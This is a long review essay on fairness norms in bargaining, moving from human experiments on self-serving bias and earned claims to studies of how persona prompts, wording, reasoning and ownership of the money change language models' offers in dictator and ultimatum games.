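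In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer tested whether such judgements cause deadlock. They gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. The motorcyclist was suing the driver for $100,000, and the pair had 30 minutes to settle. If they failed, a judge who had read the same material decided the award, and the pair paid legal fees for the delay. Before bargaining, each person predicted the judge's award and named a fair settlement.

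*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a comparison between participants who learned which side they were on before reading the testimony and participants who learned it only after reading and making their judgements, just before negotiating. Learning their side early made deadlock more likely, which suggests that these participants had read the evidence with their own interests in mind.

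*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) replicated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Early knowledge of roles again reduced settlements, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data put most of the weight on a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful because the results went in the same direction. They also found that self-serving weighting of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect. Self-serving readings therefore probably contribute to deadlock, but perhaps less than the original experiment suggested.

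In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock and colleagues tried to remove the bias. They gave the same case to 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted towards their course grades. In 23 pairs, both students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. Only 4 percent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the other 26. They also reached agreement sooner and spent half as much on legal fees. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award was under 5,000 dollars in these pairs, compared with about 22,000 in the others.

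The listing exercise came with a warning that judges' rulings are often worse than disputants expect. The warning may have lowered the students' predictions directly, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of thinking about weaknesses. But a warning alone may not be enough to reduce the bias. In earlier work, Babcock and Loewenstein told disputants about self-serving bias, and this changed neither the bias nor the settlement rate. People expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think themselves immune.

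Bias can also delay the agreements that parties do reach. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), participants negotiated under the threat of a strike that was costly to both sides. The more the parties' ideas of fairness favoured themselves, the longer the strikes lasted. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews this line of research and adds evidence from real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The field evidence makes it less likely that the bias is an artefact of the laboratory, though it cannot establish cause as an experiment can.

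### Earned claims that no longer fit the sum

Players may also disagree because one of them has earned more. In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2003) used a general knowledge quiz to give players unequal claims. In each of 45 pairs, the better performer earned a claim to 1,660 points and the other a claim to 830. A roll of the dice then usually reduced the budget from 2,490 points to 2,050, which was too little to pay both claims. The pair had 15 minutes to agree on a new division by exchanging offers and messages. If they failed to agree, they earned nothing from the bargaining.

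Winning the quiz no longer gave a player any bargaining power, since either player could block a deal. An even split was therefore possible, as was a division of two-thirds to one-third in proportion to the old claims. Before bargaining, Gächter and Riedl asked each player privately what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. On average, winners said they should get 64.0 percent, and losers said the winner should get 61.6 percent. The losers' answer is striking because an even split would have given them more and was easy to defend.

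The agreements were similar to these judgements, with winners getting 60.5 percent on average. The most common agreement was the proportional split. Only 11 percent of agreements were even splits, whereas Gächter and Riedl note that people in comparable games without prior claims almost unanimously choose the even split. Nearly half of the fairness arguments that losers sent also supported giving the winner more.

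Even so, in 23 of the 45 pairs the two players' ideas of a fair share added up to more than the whole budget. Incompatible ideas mainly delayed agreement. Among pairs that agreed, those with incompatible ideas took 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 for those with compatible ones. Pairs that settled in the last minute also had larger differences of opinion than pairs that settled earlier. This helps explain why so many bargainers reach agreement only just before a deadline, a pattern that Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker documented in 1988.

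Disagreement about fairness is more weakly linked to whether bargaining fails. Of the 44 pairs that bargained for real money, seven (16 percent) failed to agree. The two players' fairness judgements differed by an average of 4.8 percentage points in these pairs and 2 points in pairs that agreed, but the gap between the two groups was not statistically significant. Pairs that failed to agree started further apart and made smaller concessions, and both were related to what the players considered fair. Gächter and Riedl conclude that disagreement about fairness affects failure only indirectly.

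A further experiment goes against the idea that people bargain better if they judge fairness before they know their role. In it, 22 pairs answered the arbitrator question before taking the quiz. Future winners and losers gave almost identical answers, but 23 percent of the pairs still failed to agree, not significantly different from the 16 percent in the main experiment. Gächter and Riedl suggest that players reconsidered what was fair once they knew who had won. Perhaps the lawsuit experiment gave a different result because participants could read its 27 pages of testimony selectively, while the quiz produced only two numbers.

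Some players also gained by holding out for a larger share. Winners who thought they deserved more earned more on average, even counting the pairs that earned nothing. A norm can therefore benefit the player it favours even when it delays agreement and causes some deals to fail.

### Measuring what people consider appropriate

These experiments mostly infer norms from what people do or from their private opinions. Krupka and Weber's 2013 method measures norms more directly. Participants read about every possible action in a game and rate each one on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. They earn a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen action matches the most common rating among the other participants.

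The bonus rewards participants for reporting what they expect others to say. A participant may see nothing wrong with keeping £7 out of £10, but if she expects most people to disapprove, she earns more by rating it inappropriate. The task is a coordination game without communication, and a shared norm is its most natural focal point. It therefore measures what people expect others to approve of, which is close to the definition of a fairness norm. It doesn't measure whether they would follow the norm at a cost to themselves.

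Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, applied the method to language models that make decisions on a person's behalf. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran two experiments. In the first, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated the eleven ways to divide £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game. Half rated divisions made by a person, and the rest rated divisions made by a model to which a person had delegated the decision.

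The even split got the highest average rating in both groups, so delegation didn't change the norm. But participants judged most divisions less appropriate when a model made them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rating fell by 0.21 for a £4 gift and by 0.20 for the even split of £5. The fall was smaller for gifts above £5 and not significant for gifts of £8 or more. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people disapprove of stinginess more strongly when it comes from a model. That fits the overall pattern, but the even split lost almost as much approval as the £4 gift. Some participants may have objected to delegation itself.

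In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. When a model responded to a person's offer, the ratings did not differ significantly from those for a human responder. People therefore seem willing to let a model refuse offers for them, although Niszczota and Antoniou had expected them to object.

When the model made the offer and a person responded, participants considered rejection more appropriate overall, but the difference was significant only for offers of more than half. For an offer of 8 out of 10, rejection was rated 0.15 more appropriate. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people also want a model to be fair to the person it represents, and giving away 8 of that person's 10 dollars is unfair to them. An agent prompted to be selfless could therefore break a norm by being too generous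 with someone else's money.

The ratings measure what people consider appropriate, not how they bargain against models, and they come from only two wealthy Western countries. In some experiments, people have rejected low offers from an AI system more often than the same offers from a person.

### What this predicts for prompted agents

If prompted agents behave like people, two agents with identical roles and the same instruction to split evenly should agree almost every time. But people do this without being told, so we would learn little from the result about the value of the prompt. A more demanding test would give the agents chips of different values or unequal earned claims. An instruction to "be fair" might then make agreement harder if the agents interpreted it differently, because each would have a principle to defend, while two greedy agents could make concessions without giving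 one up.

A more effective prompt would name the quantity to equalise. It should also tell each agent that the other has the same instruction, since people in Roth and Murnighan's experiment failed to agree most often when they had to guess what the other player knew. If designers cannot choose one norm in advance, they could ask each agent to list weaknesses in its own case before it makes an offer. Just warning an agent that it may be biased seems less promising, because disputants who received such a warning applied it only to their opponents.

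Experimenters would also need to count both bargaining rounds and failed deals. In Gächter and Riedl's experiment, incompatible ideas of fairness clearly prolonged bargaining but had no significant direct effect on the failure rate. Two agents with different norms might therefore appear to bargain successfully when the time limit is long, but fail much more often when it is short.

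## Dictator-game experiments: how far prompts change giving

The dictator game is the simplest test of a fairness prompt because the recipient can't reject the offer. It shows how much money a model will give up because of one sentence of description, and whether that sentence has the same effect on different models. It can't show whether two agents will agree.

### The first persona experiments

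In one of the earliest attempts, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) gave GPT-3 dictator games that Charness and Rabin had run with people in 2002. The dictator in these games chooses between two fixed divisions instead of naming a share. In one game, she gets 400 either way and decides whether the other player gets 400 or 750. Only 31 percent of people chose the equal division.

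Before each game, Horton told the model that it cared only about fairness between the players, only about their total payoff, or only about its own payoff. In a fourth condition, he gave it no persona. The most capable version, text-davinci-003, mostly chose as the personas implied. With the total-payoff persona, it always chose the larger total, and with the selfish persona, it chose whatever paid it most. When its own payoff was 400 either way, the selfish persona chose the option that gave the other player 750.

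The fairness persona chose the more equal division in every game but one. In that game, the dictator could take 200 and leave the other player 800, or leave both with nothing. The second option is perfectly equal, so a player who cared only about fairness would choose it, but the model took the 200, as had all of Charness and Rabin's human participants.

An ultimatum-game responder offered 200 out of 1,000 faces the same two outcomes. An agent with this persona might therefore accept an offer that its instructions, read literally, require it to refuse. The comparison isn't exact, because a responder knows that the proposer chose the unequal division. People often reject offers that low, although no one in Charness and Rabin's game destroyed the money.

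Without a persona, the model chose the largest total, so by default it favoured efficiency over equality in these games. Smaller versions of GPT-3 almost always chose the option listed first, whatever the persona. Horton also checked whether text-davinci-003 was repeating results from its training data. The model's estimates of the share of people who had chosen the first option in four of the games were 59, 57, 43 and 16 percent. The true figures were 31, 78, 100 and 52 percent, so it had at least not memorised them.

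No single persona reproduced the variety of human choices. Horton calculated that the closest match was a population of about 15 percent fair, 32 percent efficient and 52 percent selfish agents. Each persona had only one wording, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of an attitude from the effect of the sentence describing it.

### Five roles in three wordings each

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, dealt with that problem by writing three descriptions for each of five roles. The altruistic role, for instance, could be a selfless philanthropist, a compassionate social worker or a devoted environmentalist. For the control role, they described the model as a participant in a psychology experiment or a helpful assistant, or gave no description. None of the descriptions mentioned payoffs, so Phelps and Russell could reuse them in other games.

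Phelps and Russell combined each of the 15 prompts with 30 random variations in format, such as capital letters, the partner's pronoun, the labels on the options and whether the model had to explain its choice. This gave them 450 simulated participants. Each played the dictator game three times at each of two randomness settings on three versions of GPT-3.5, and could give away any whole number of dollars from 0 to 4. After they removed refusals and invalid answers, 7,865 decisions remained.

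| Role | One of its three descriptions | Average share given | Median share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Selfless philanthropist | 44% | 50% |
| Cooperative | Diplomatic negotiator | 38% | 50% |
| Control | Helpful assistant | 18% | 0% |
| Selfish | Shrewd businessperson | 5% | 0% |
| Competitive | Ruthless equities trader | 3% | 0% |

The 41-percentage-point gap between the top and bottom roles is large, and it shows that a model can turn a character description into a decision about money. But the averages make the roles look more finely graded than they were, because most participants gave either nothing or an even split of 2 dollars. Changing the role mainly changed how often the model chose the even split.

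Altruistic participants gave the most on average, as Phelps and Russell had expected, but not significantly more than cooperative participants in any of the three model versions. One possible reason is that the environmentalist is committed to the planet, which doesn't imply generosity toward an investment partner. The selfish and competitive roles were also statistically indistinguishable, so the five roles produced only three clearly different levels of giving.

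A few participants seem to have acted against their role. The selfish group gave 5 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The standard deviation could not be that large if everyone gave half or less, so some selfish participants must have given more than half. The model may have confused the option labels, which Phelps and Russell had shuffled.

The instructions also conflicted with the generous roles, because they set every participant the goal of earning money for itself and then added that its decisions should fit its role. Phelps and Russell knew of this potential conflict but kept the wording the same so that only the role would differ. Participants in the control group had no generous role to counter the instruction to earn money, which may be why they gave so little.

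The same participants also played six rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a scripted partner. In any one round, a player earned more by defecting, but both players earned more if both cooperated than if both defected. The roles made less difference in this game. Selfish participants cooperated 41 percent of the time and altruistic ones 67 percent, a gap of 26 points, compared with 39 in the dictator game.

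Several roles also failed to produce the expected behavior, in ways that would matter in bargaining. Phelps and Russell had predicted that selfish participants would almost always defect, but in the two older model versions these participants cooperated more with partners who cooperated. Altruistic participants in those versions cooperated less with partners who defected, although their role implied unconditional cooperation. In the newest version, altruistic participants kept cooperating at least three-quarters of the time. Cooperative participants were more forgiving than expected, treating a partner who always defected much like one who defected first and then copied their moves.

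### Social value orientation as a dose

Role descriptions don't say how generous to be. Social value orientation, a measure that psychologists use for the weight a person puts on someone else's payoff, offers a way to state this as a number. They often write it as an angle θ, with the player maximising

*U* = cos θ × (own payoff) + sin θ × (other's payoff)

At a social value orientation of 0 degrees, a player cares only about her own payoff, at 45 degrees she values both payoffs equally, and at 90 degrees she cares only about the other player's. A negative angle means she wants the other player to lose. The tangent of the angle is the weight she puts on the other player's dollar relative to her own, so a player who counts the other's dollar as 50 cents has an angle of about 27 degrees. An experimenter conditions a model on social value orientation by putting the angle or weight in the prompt.

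Horton's selfish persona corresponds to 0 degrees and his total-payoff persona to 45. His fairness persona has no angle because its preferences depend on the gap between the payoffs.

As with any fixed weight, an agent that does the arithmetic correctly jumps from giving nothing to giving everything, at 45 degrees in the ordinary dictator game. The threshold is lower when the other player gains more than the dictator gives up. In another of Charness and Rabin's games, the dictator could keep 600 and leave the other player 300, or take 500 and leave the other 700. Giving up 100 brings the other player 400, so any weight above a quarter, or an angle above about 14 degrees, is enough. An agent with a weight of 0.3 should therefore make the same choice as one with a weight of 0.9 in both games.

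If a model's gifts rose smoothly with the weight in its prompt when the recipient got one dollar for each dollar given, the model would be treating the weight as a rough hint about how generous to be rather than as a formula. Such a model might suit an owner who wanted a moderately generous agent. But the owner couldn't calculate the effect of a given weight and would have to test each model.

A gradual change in the average gift can also hide abrupt changes in individual choices. Suppose a model either splits the sum evenly or gives nothing, and a higher dose raises the share of even splits from 40 to 60 percent of games. The average gift rises from 20 to 30 percent of the sum, but someone who sends the model into one negotiation will see it give either half or nothing. Phelps and Russell's results had roughly this form. The average gift was 20 points higher in the cooperative role than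 in the control role, while the median rose from nothing to half.

### Personas that don't mention sharing

All of these prompts describe or strongly suggest an attitude towards other people's payoffs. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) tested personas that don't. Each agent had a random profile of age, gender, education, marital status, race, income and occupation, along with one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Ma ran 10,000 trials on each of ten models, GPT-4o and nine open-weight models.

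Both players began with the same amount of money, and the dictator received an extra 10 to 100 dollars to keep or share, so giving away half of the extra money left the players equal. In some trials the dictator could also take money from the other player. Ma also varied whether the two were friends or strangers.

Most of the models' gifts clustered at nothing and at half. In the human data that Ma used for comparison, 36 percent of dictators gave nothing, 17 percent gave half and 5 percent gave everything, with the rest spread in between. Assigning the models random personas did not produce a similar spread.

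The effects of the profiles also differed between models. A higher household income made agents more generous in the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families but less generous in Phi-3 and Qwen2.5. The effect of gender changed with model size even within the Llama family. GPT-4o did not match the human pattern on any of the demographic traits. Ma concludes that giving a model a human-like identity is not enough to make it behave like a human.

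Some of these comparisons are less reliable than the number of trials suggests, because Ma kept only trials in which the model had calculated both players' payoffs correctly. These made up 96 percent of trials for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 5 percent for the smallest Qwen model, whose results therefore come from 535 unusual trials.

Ignoring a demographic profile is a different failure from keeping everything when prompted to be altruistic, because a profile of a married accountant includes no instruction about how much to give. Ma suggests that developers' efforts to remove stereotypes may have made some models less responsive to demographic details. In a later draft, Horton and co-authors offer another explanation, which is that such personas rely on the model to predict how a person's traits would affect a choice in this particular game, and when it can't, it may fall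 back on a caricature. It seems safer to prompt a bargaining agent with an attitude than with a description of a person who might have it.

### Changes of wording

Einwiller and colleagues measured how much giving varies with wording alone, without personas. They ran each of ten neutral instructions ten times on each of eight models, which gave up to 100 answers per model in each condition.

Most models typically split the money evenly, whatever the wording. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 hardly departed from this. The share Gemini 2.0 Flash gave changed sharply after small changes to the instruction. It gave far more when the money was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin", although both names refer to the same currency. It also gave a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. Grok 3 mini was also erratic, and Mixtral was to some extent.

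The system prompt sometimes affected giving as well. Short prompts such as "You are an assistant" had little effect on most models. Einwiller and colleagues also tried longer system prompts from commercial chat products. Those from DeepSeek and Grok made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini noticeably more generous, while the one from Claude changed little. A fairness persona may therefore have a different effect when a company adds it to an existing product than when a researcher tests it alone.

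Whether a persona's effect exceeds this background variation depends on the model and the personas compared. For Claude 3 Haiku, even a change of ten percentage points would be easy to distinguish from the background variation. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimenter who used only one wording per persona could easily mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the persona.

Phelps and Russell varied both the roles and the wording in their GPT-3.5 prompts, so the effects of the two can be compared directly. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024), a preprint of the same study, reports both on one statistical scale, where a higher number means a stronger tendency to give. For the June 2023 model, the cooperative role was 4.6 points above the selfish one, and the altruistic role was 2.7 above the control. Participants with the same role but different descriptions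 or formatting had a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

Replacing a selfish role with a cooperative one therefore had more than three times the effect of a typical change in wording and format. But the altruistic role was only 0.6 points above the cooperative one, less than half the effect of a typical wording change. A researcher who tested only one description of each role might well have found the cooperative agent more generous. Prompts can reliably separate opposite attitudes, but showing that one generous persona works better than another requires testing many versions of each.

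Loose wording also makes it easy for researchers to get the result they want. The later draft of Horton's paper warns that they can try many prompts and report only the favourable ones, since each trial costs almost nothing. It recommends publishing the code and repeating each experiment with variations that the researcher doesn't fully control, such as translating the prompt into another language and back.

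### Models that reason before answering

Developers can also change how much a model gives without editing the prompt. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, with similar models that answer directly. Each model played a 100-point dictator game 100 times, without a persona. The instructions said that everything else, including which strategies were preferable, was uncertain.

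| Models compared | Share given without reasoning | Share given with reasoning | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6% | 42.0% | −7.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 41.0% | 32.1% | −8.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 47.3% | 29.7% | −17.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 48.8% | 27.6% | −21.2 |

All four reasoning models gave significantly less than their non-reasoning counterparts. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because it switches reasoning on and off in a single model. In the other pairs, the two models may also differ in their training.

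The reasoning model o1 and DeepSeek R1 both gave less on average than GPT-4o, but in different ways. GPT-4o split the points evenly in 99 of 100 games. o1 gave nothing in 16 games, and its average and standard deviation exactly match an even split in the other 84. So o1 usually followed the same norm as GPT-4o but sometimes dropped it completely. DeepSeek R1 gave a little over a quarter of the points almost every time. That is close to the human average of 28 percent, but R1 varied far less than human dictators do.

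Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o itself to reason in a different game. Four players each decided whether to keep 100 points or put them into a shared pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly, but in 33 percent when it had to write out 15 steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again cut contributions by more than half.

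These results suggest that reasoning itself reduces generosity, though the content of the reasoning steps may have contributed. GPT-4o generated the steps from the game's instructions, and in an example Li and Shirado describe, the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. This step in effect added a selfish prompt. Reasoning may lower giving in the same way in ordinary use, but the results don't show whether a different list of steps would have increased giving.

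Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback teaches models to share readily, while reasoning techniques come partly from programs built to win games such as poker. They did not test this possibility.

The four pairs date from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't establish that later reasoning models also give less. The pattern may not hold for every model of that period either. Grok 3 mini also reasons before it answers, yet it often gave away most of the money in Einwiller and colleagues' experiments. The experiments had no non-reasoning version to compare it with, so it might have given even more without reasoning.

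Reasoning lowered giving by 8 to 21 points. The altruistic role raised it by 26 points in GPT-3.5, and the selfish role lowered it by 13. Pairing a generous persona with a reasoning model may therefore weaken the persona's effect, although none of these experiments tested the two together.

### Why the starting point matters

Three of Li and Shirado's four non-reasoning models gave between 47 and 50 percent without any persona. Because GPT-4o was already giving almost half, a prompt to split evenly could raise its average gift by less than half a percentage point, while a selfish prompt could lower it by almost 50 points. An experimenter who tried both might wrongly conclude that models respond to selfish instructions and ignore fair ones.

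A dictator can give everything, so half is not a ceiling, although it is often called one. Several of Einwiller and colleagues' models often gave more than half without being told to. The limit seems to come from how models interpret generosity. In Phelps and Russell's altruistic group, at least half of the participants gave exactly 2 of their 4 dollars. Even when prompted with a description of a selfless philanthropist or a devoted social worker, GPT-3.5 mostly chose the even split that other models choose by default.

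GPT-3.5 gave only 18 percent in Phelps and Russell's control group, so the generous roles had more room to change its behaviour than the selfish ones. This starting point is not a fixed property of the model. Phelps and Russell cite an earlier experiment by Brookins and DeBacker in which GPT-3.5 shared more fairly than people did. Phelps and Russell instructed the model to earn money for itself, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

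Bargaining agents are more likely to start out like Phelps and Russell's control group than like GPT-4o, which split evenly. Someone who sends an agent to buy a car will tell it to get a low price, and that instruction may suppress the model's habit of splitting evenly, leaving room for a fairness prompt to increase giving. In Phelps and Russell's game, the cooperative role raised the average gift from 18 to 38 percent even though the instruction to earn money remained in place. A test of a fairness prompt should therefore include the commercial instructions that will compete with it, because we can't tell whether the prompt works if the model would share evenly without it.

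## Ultimatum-game experiments: offers and rejections by a single model

In the ultimatum game, a fairness prompt should lead a proposer to offer more and a responder to refuse divisions that a selfish player would accept. Most experiments test one role at a time, with a fixed offer or no partner, so they show what each side would do but not how a negotiation between two prompted agents would end.

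### Offers and thresholds without a persona

Araujo and Uhlig asked six models to play both roles with $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, repeating each combination of conditions at least 50 times. As proposer, each model stated how much to keep and give. As responder, it named the lowest share it would accept, without seeing an offer.

| Model | Average offer | Average minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
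| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

People offer about 40 percent on average. Only the larger Llama model comes close, and its average combines very different behaviour in different conditions. Each model's average offer is above its own average threshold, which suggests that most of these models would usually reach a deal with a copy of themselves. They might not reach one with each other, because GPT-5 mini's average offer of 7.5 percent is below the average threshold of every other model in the table, and Gemma's and DeepSeek's average offers are below the thresholds of Mistral and the smaller Llama.

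The thresholds may not predict what the models would do with a real offer. Araujo and Uhlig asked for the lowest share the responder should or would accept but didn't say the answer would be binding, so a model could answer as if asked what share is reasonable. The responder prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) does explain that any offer below the stated number leaves both players with nothing.

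The amount at stake also changed most models' offers. Each tenfold increase lowered the offer by about 13 percentage points for the smaller Llama model, 9 for the larger one and 5 for DeepSeek and Mistral. It raised Gemma's offer by almost 6 points and made no significant difference to GPT-5 mini's. Most of these effects are much larger than the one Oosterbeek and colleagues found in people. A fairness prompt that works with 10 dollars therefore needs to be retested with the sums an agent will handle.

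### Whom the model acts for

Araujo and Uhlig also varied who owned the money. In half the prompts, the model played for itself, and in the other half, a user who owned the money asked it for advice. The opponent was either a person or another AI system.

With the stakes and the opponent held constant, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 72 percentage points less when advising a person than when playing for itself. With 10 dollars to split with another AI system, it offered around 92 percent when playing for itself but told a user in the same position to offer around 20 percent. In Phelps and Russell's dictator games, by comparison, the amounts given under the most generous and most selfish roles differed by 41 points. Most other models changed less. DeepSeek offered 13 points less when advising a person, GPT-5 mini 10 less and the smaller Llama 5 less, while Gemma and Mistral hardly changed. Offers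 also depended on the opponent, but the direction varied by model. DeepSeek offered human responders 27 points more than AI responders, while Gemma offered humans 24 points less.

The change of owner may not explain the whole shift in Llama's offers. Only the prompts that requested advice included the phrase "economic problem", which alone might lead a model towards textbook answers. The answer form could also have confused the models. The prompt described the entire 10 dollars as money to distribute between two players, but the form used "distribute" only for the other player's part, so a model that missed the difference might enter all 10 dollars there. Araujo and Uhlig argue that the very generous offers are not errors, because the models justified them in their written explanations. But like Horton, they used only one wording for each condition.

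Later models seem to behave less erratically. Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. All five made average offers of between 30 and 47 percent. Each offered 4 to 25 points more to a human responder, and set an acceptance threshold 11 to 26 points higher when it acted for a person.

Araujo and Uhlig found nearly the reverse for thresholds, with five of the six models accepting less on a person's behalf and only the smaller Llama demanding more. Gu attributes the narrower range of offers to training that pushes models towards human norms, and suggests that this training makes models behave as if they were human. The range could also have narrowed because most of the earlier models were small enough to run on a laptop. In either case, an experimenter who wants to measure the effect of a fairness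 persona has to state whose money the agent is dividing and keep that constant.

### Generosity as protection against rejection

The models in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment explained each decision. Many explanations for generous offers described rejection as the main danger and a larger offer as the way to avoid it. When fairness was mentioned, it was most often as a means of getting the offer accepted. Some explanations also described giving more as safer because the responder's needs or threshold were unknown.

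Offering more than half is usually a poor way to guard against rejection. In one case, Mistral recommended that a user keep 1 dollar and give 9 to an AI responder. Even if the responder were certain to accept 9 dollars, offering 5 would earn the user more on average unless the responder refused even splits more than four times in five. Human responders almost never refuse even splits, and the lowest offer Mistral itself would accept as a responder averaged less than half.

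In the January 2026 version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig reported as their third main finding that proposers give up a large share of the money they could have earned, and suggested that training for politeness might be partly responsible. Their revised abstract for the National Bureau of Economic Research drops this finding and instead states that the seemingly altruistic offers reflect the risk of rejection.

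The reason a model offers 90 percent affects how to change the offer. An instruction to split evenly should lower it if the model is putting the other player first. If the high offer is meant to avoid a rejection, information about what responders accept may help more than giving the model a new character. But the models' explanations are weak evidence of motive, and Araujo and Uhlig themselves warn that a stated rationale doesn't show how a model arrived at its offer.

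The earlier finding also combined opposite mistakes by different models. To estimate how much money the models missed out on, Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a human responder accepts any offer of at least a quarter of the sum. Playing for itself against a person, Llama 3.3 70B missed out on about 97 percent of what it could have earned because it gave nearly everything away. GPT-5 mini missed out on about 60 percent because many of its offers were too low to be accepted. A prompt to split evenly would help both models by lowering Llama's offers and raising GPT-5 mini's.

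Removing the veto is a better test of whether the risk of rejection drives the offers. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models play both games with nearly the same instructions. Only five consistently, or almost consistently, offered more when the other player had a veto: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more to a recipient without a veto.

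Polachek and colleagues conclude that these five failed to distinguish between the games, but the instructions could also explain the result. The wording came from an experiment in India that was designed to elicit low offers. Both versions recommended giving as little as possible, but only the ultimatum version added that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount. A model that took this advice literally might therefore offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood that the responder could reject the offer.

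Some models stayed close to an even split under the same instructions. When advised to offer the minimum, GPT-5.1 still offered 45 percent on average, compared with 19 percent for the people in the Indian experiment and 4 percent for DeepSeek-R1. All the prompts began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. Polachek and colleagues repeated this request at the end of some prompts, which raised offers in seven of the ten models.

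### Personalities from fair to ruthless

Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these persona experiments in *When artificial minds negotiate*, with more than 400,000 decisions by 17 open-weight models. They used the dark factor of personality, which is what narcissism, psychopathy and similar traits have in common. People who score high on it pursue their own interests at other people's expense.

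Each prompt explained the trait, gave the agent a level from 1 to 5 and described that level. At level 1, the agent prioritised fairness and cooperation over personal gain. At level 3, it balanced its own interests with those of others. At level 5, it ruthlessly pursued its own interests, was willing to inflict harm and might enjoy other people's suffering.

In this simplified ultimatum game, a proposer with 40 euros could offer either 20 euros or 8. A responder was always offered 8 euros and could accept or reject it, with rejection leaving both players with nothing. The rules matched those of an experiment with 4,166 people whose dark-factor scores psychologists had measured.

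Proposers followed the prompts closely. They chose the even split 91 percent of the time at level 1, 77 percent at level 2, 42 percent at level 3 and 17 percent at level 5. Among people, the share fell from 90 percent at the lowest scores to 34 percent at the highest. The models therefore matched fair people well but exaggerated the selfishness of selfish ones. Since an agent could offer only 50 or 20 percent, the average offer fell by only about 22 percentage points between levels 1 and 5. The change was much larger, at 72 points, when Llama 3.3 70B advised a person.

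The responders' behaviour is harder to interpret. They accepted the 8 euros 69 percent of the time at level 1, 92 percent at level 3 and 75 percent at level 5. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models resist the most selfish descriptions. A simpler explanation is that the responders are following their descriptions. A fair responder may refuse because 8 euros out of 40 is unfair, while a responder who enjoys other people's suffering may refuse because it costs the proposer 32 euros and the responder only 8. A moderately selfish responder has neither reason to refuse, so it accepts.

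The models also differed far more from one another as responders than as proposers. Five of the 17 accepted every offer at every level, while one accepted only about 20 percent of offers. The assigned level accounted for 37 percent of the variation in proposers' choices. For responders, it accounted for only 4 percent, while the model accounted for 42 percent. The choice of model may therefore matter more than the choice of personality for an agent that will receive offers.

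It is unclear how well the responders fit the human data, because Ferraz and colleagues describe those data inconsistently. They write in their introduction that people with high scores accepted more unfair offers, but in their results that these people rejected more. The odds ratio they report for acceptance, 0.40 for each standard deviation increase in the trait, supports the second description. Average acceptance rates were 80 percent for models and 81 percent for people, but this similarity means little because the models were spread evenly over the five levels and people's scores were not.

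The responders' written justifications changed even when their choices didn't, so the justifications are a misleading guide to how fairly a responder plays. Across both roles, the share of justifications that mentioned fairness fell from 89 percent at level 1 to 9 percent at level 5. Ferraz and colleagues take this as evidence that the models process the personality but don't act on it. However, the answer format put the decision before the justification, so unless a model had reasoned beforehand, its justification could only explain a choice it had already made.

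### Descriptions that mention refusal

Ferraz and colleagues then gave five of the models more explicit descriptions of the responder. The fair responder was described as feeling compelled to respond to unfair treatment even at a cost, and the selfish one as considering 8 euros better than nothing. Selfish responders now accepted more often than fair ones, as a simple account of self-interest predicts, and the correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to 0.46.

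The explicit prompts also moved every model's acceptance rates further from the human rates. These prompts almost specified which choice to make, so the result mainly shows that the models follow instructions. It also suggests why the original prompts had little effect. "You prioritize fairness and cooperation" gives a proposer a rough idea of what to do, but for a responder, fairness may favour rejecting an offer while cooperation favours accepting it.

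Altruism and fairness can conflict when a responder receives a low offer, since altruism favours accepting it and fairness favours rejecting it. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) compares responders under three conditions: neutral instructions, a persona focused on altruism and fairness, and altered internal activity. A persona that combines the two motives could leave the acceptance rate unchanged even if the model follows both.

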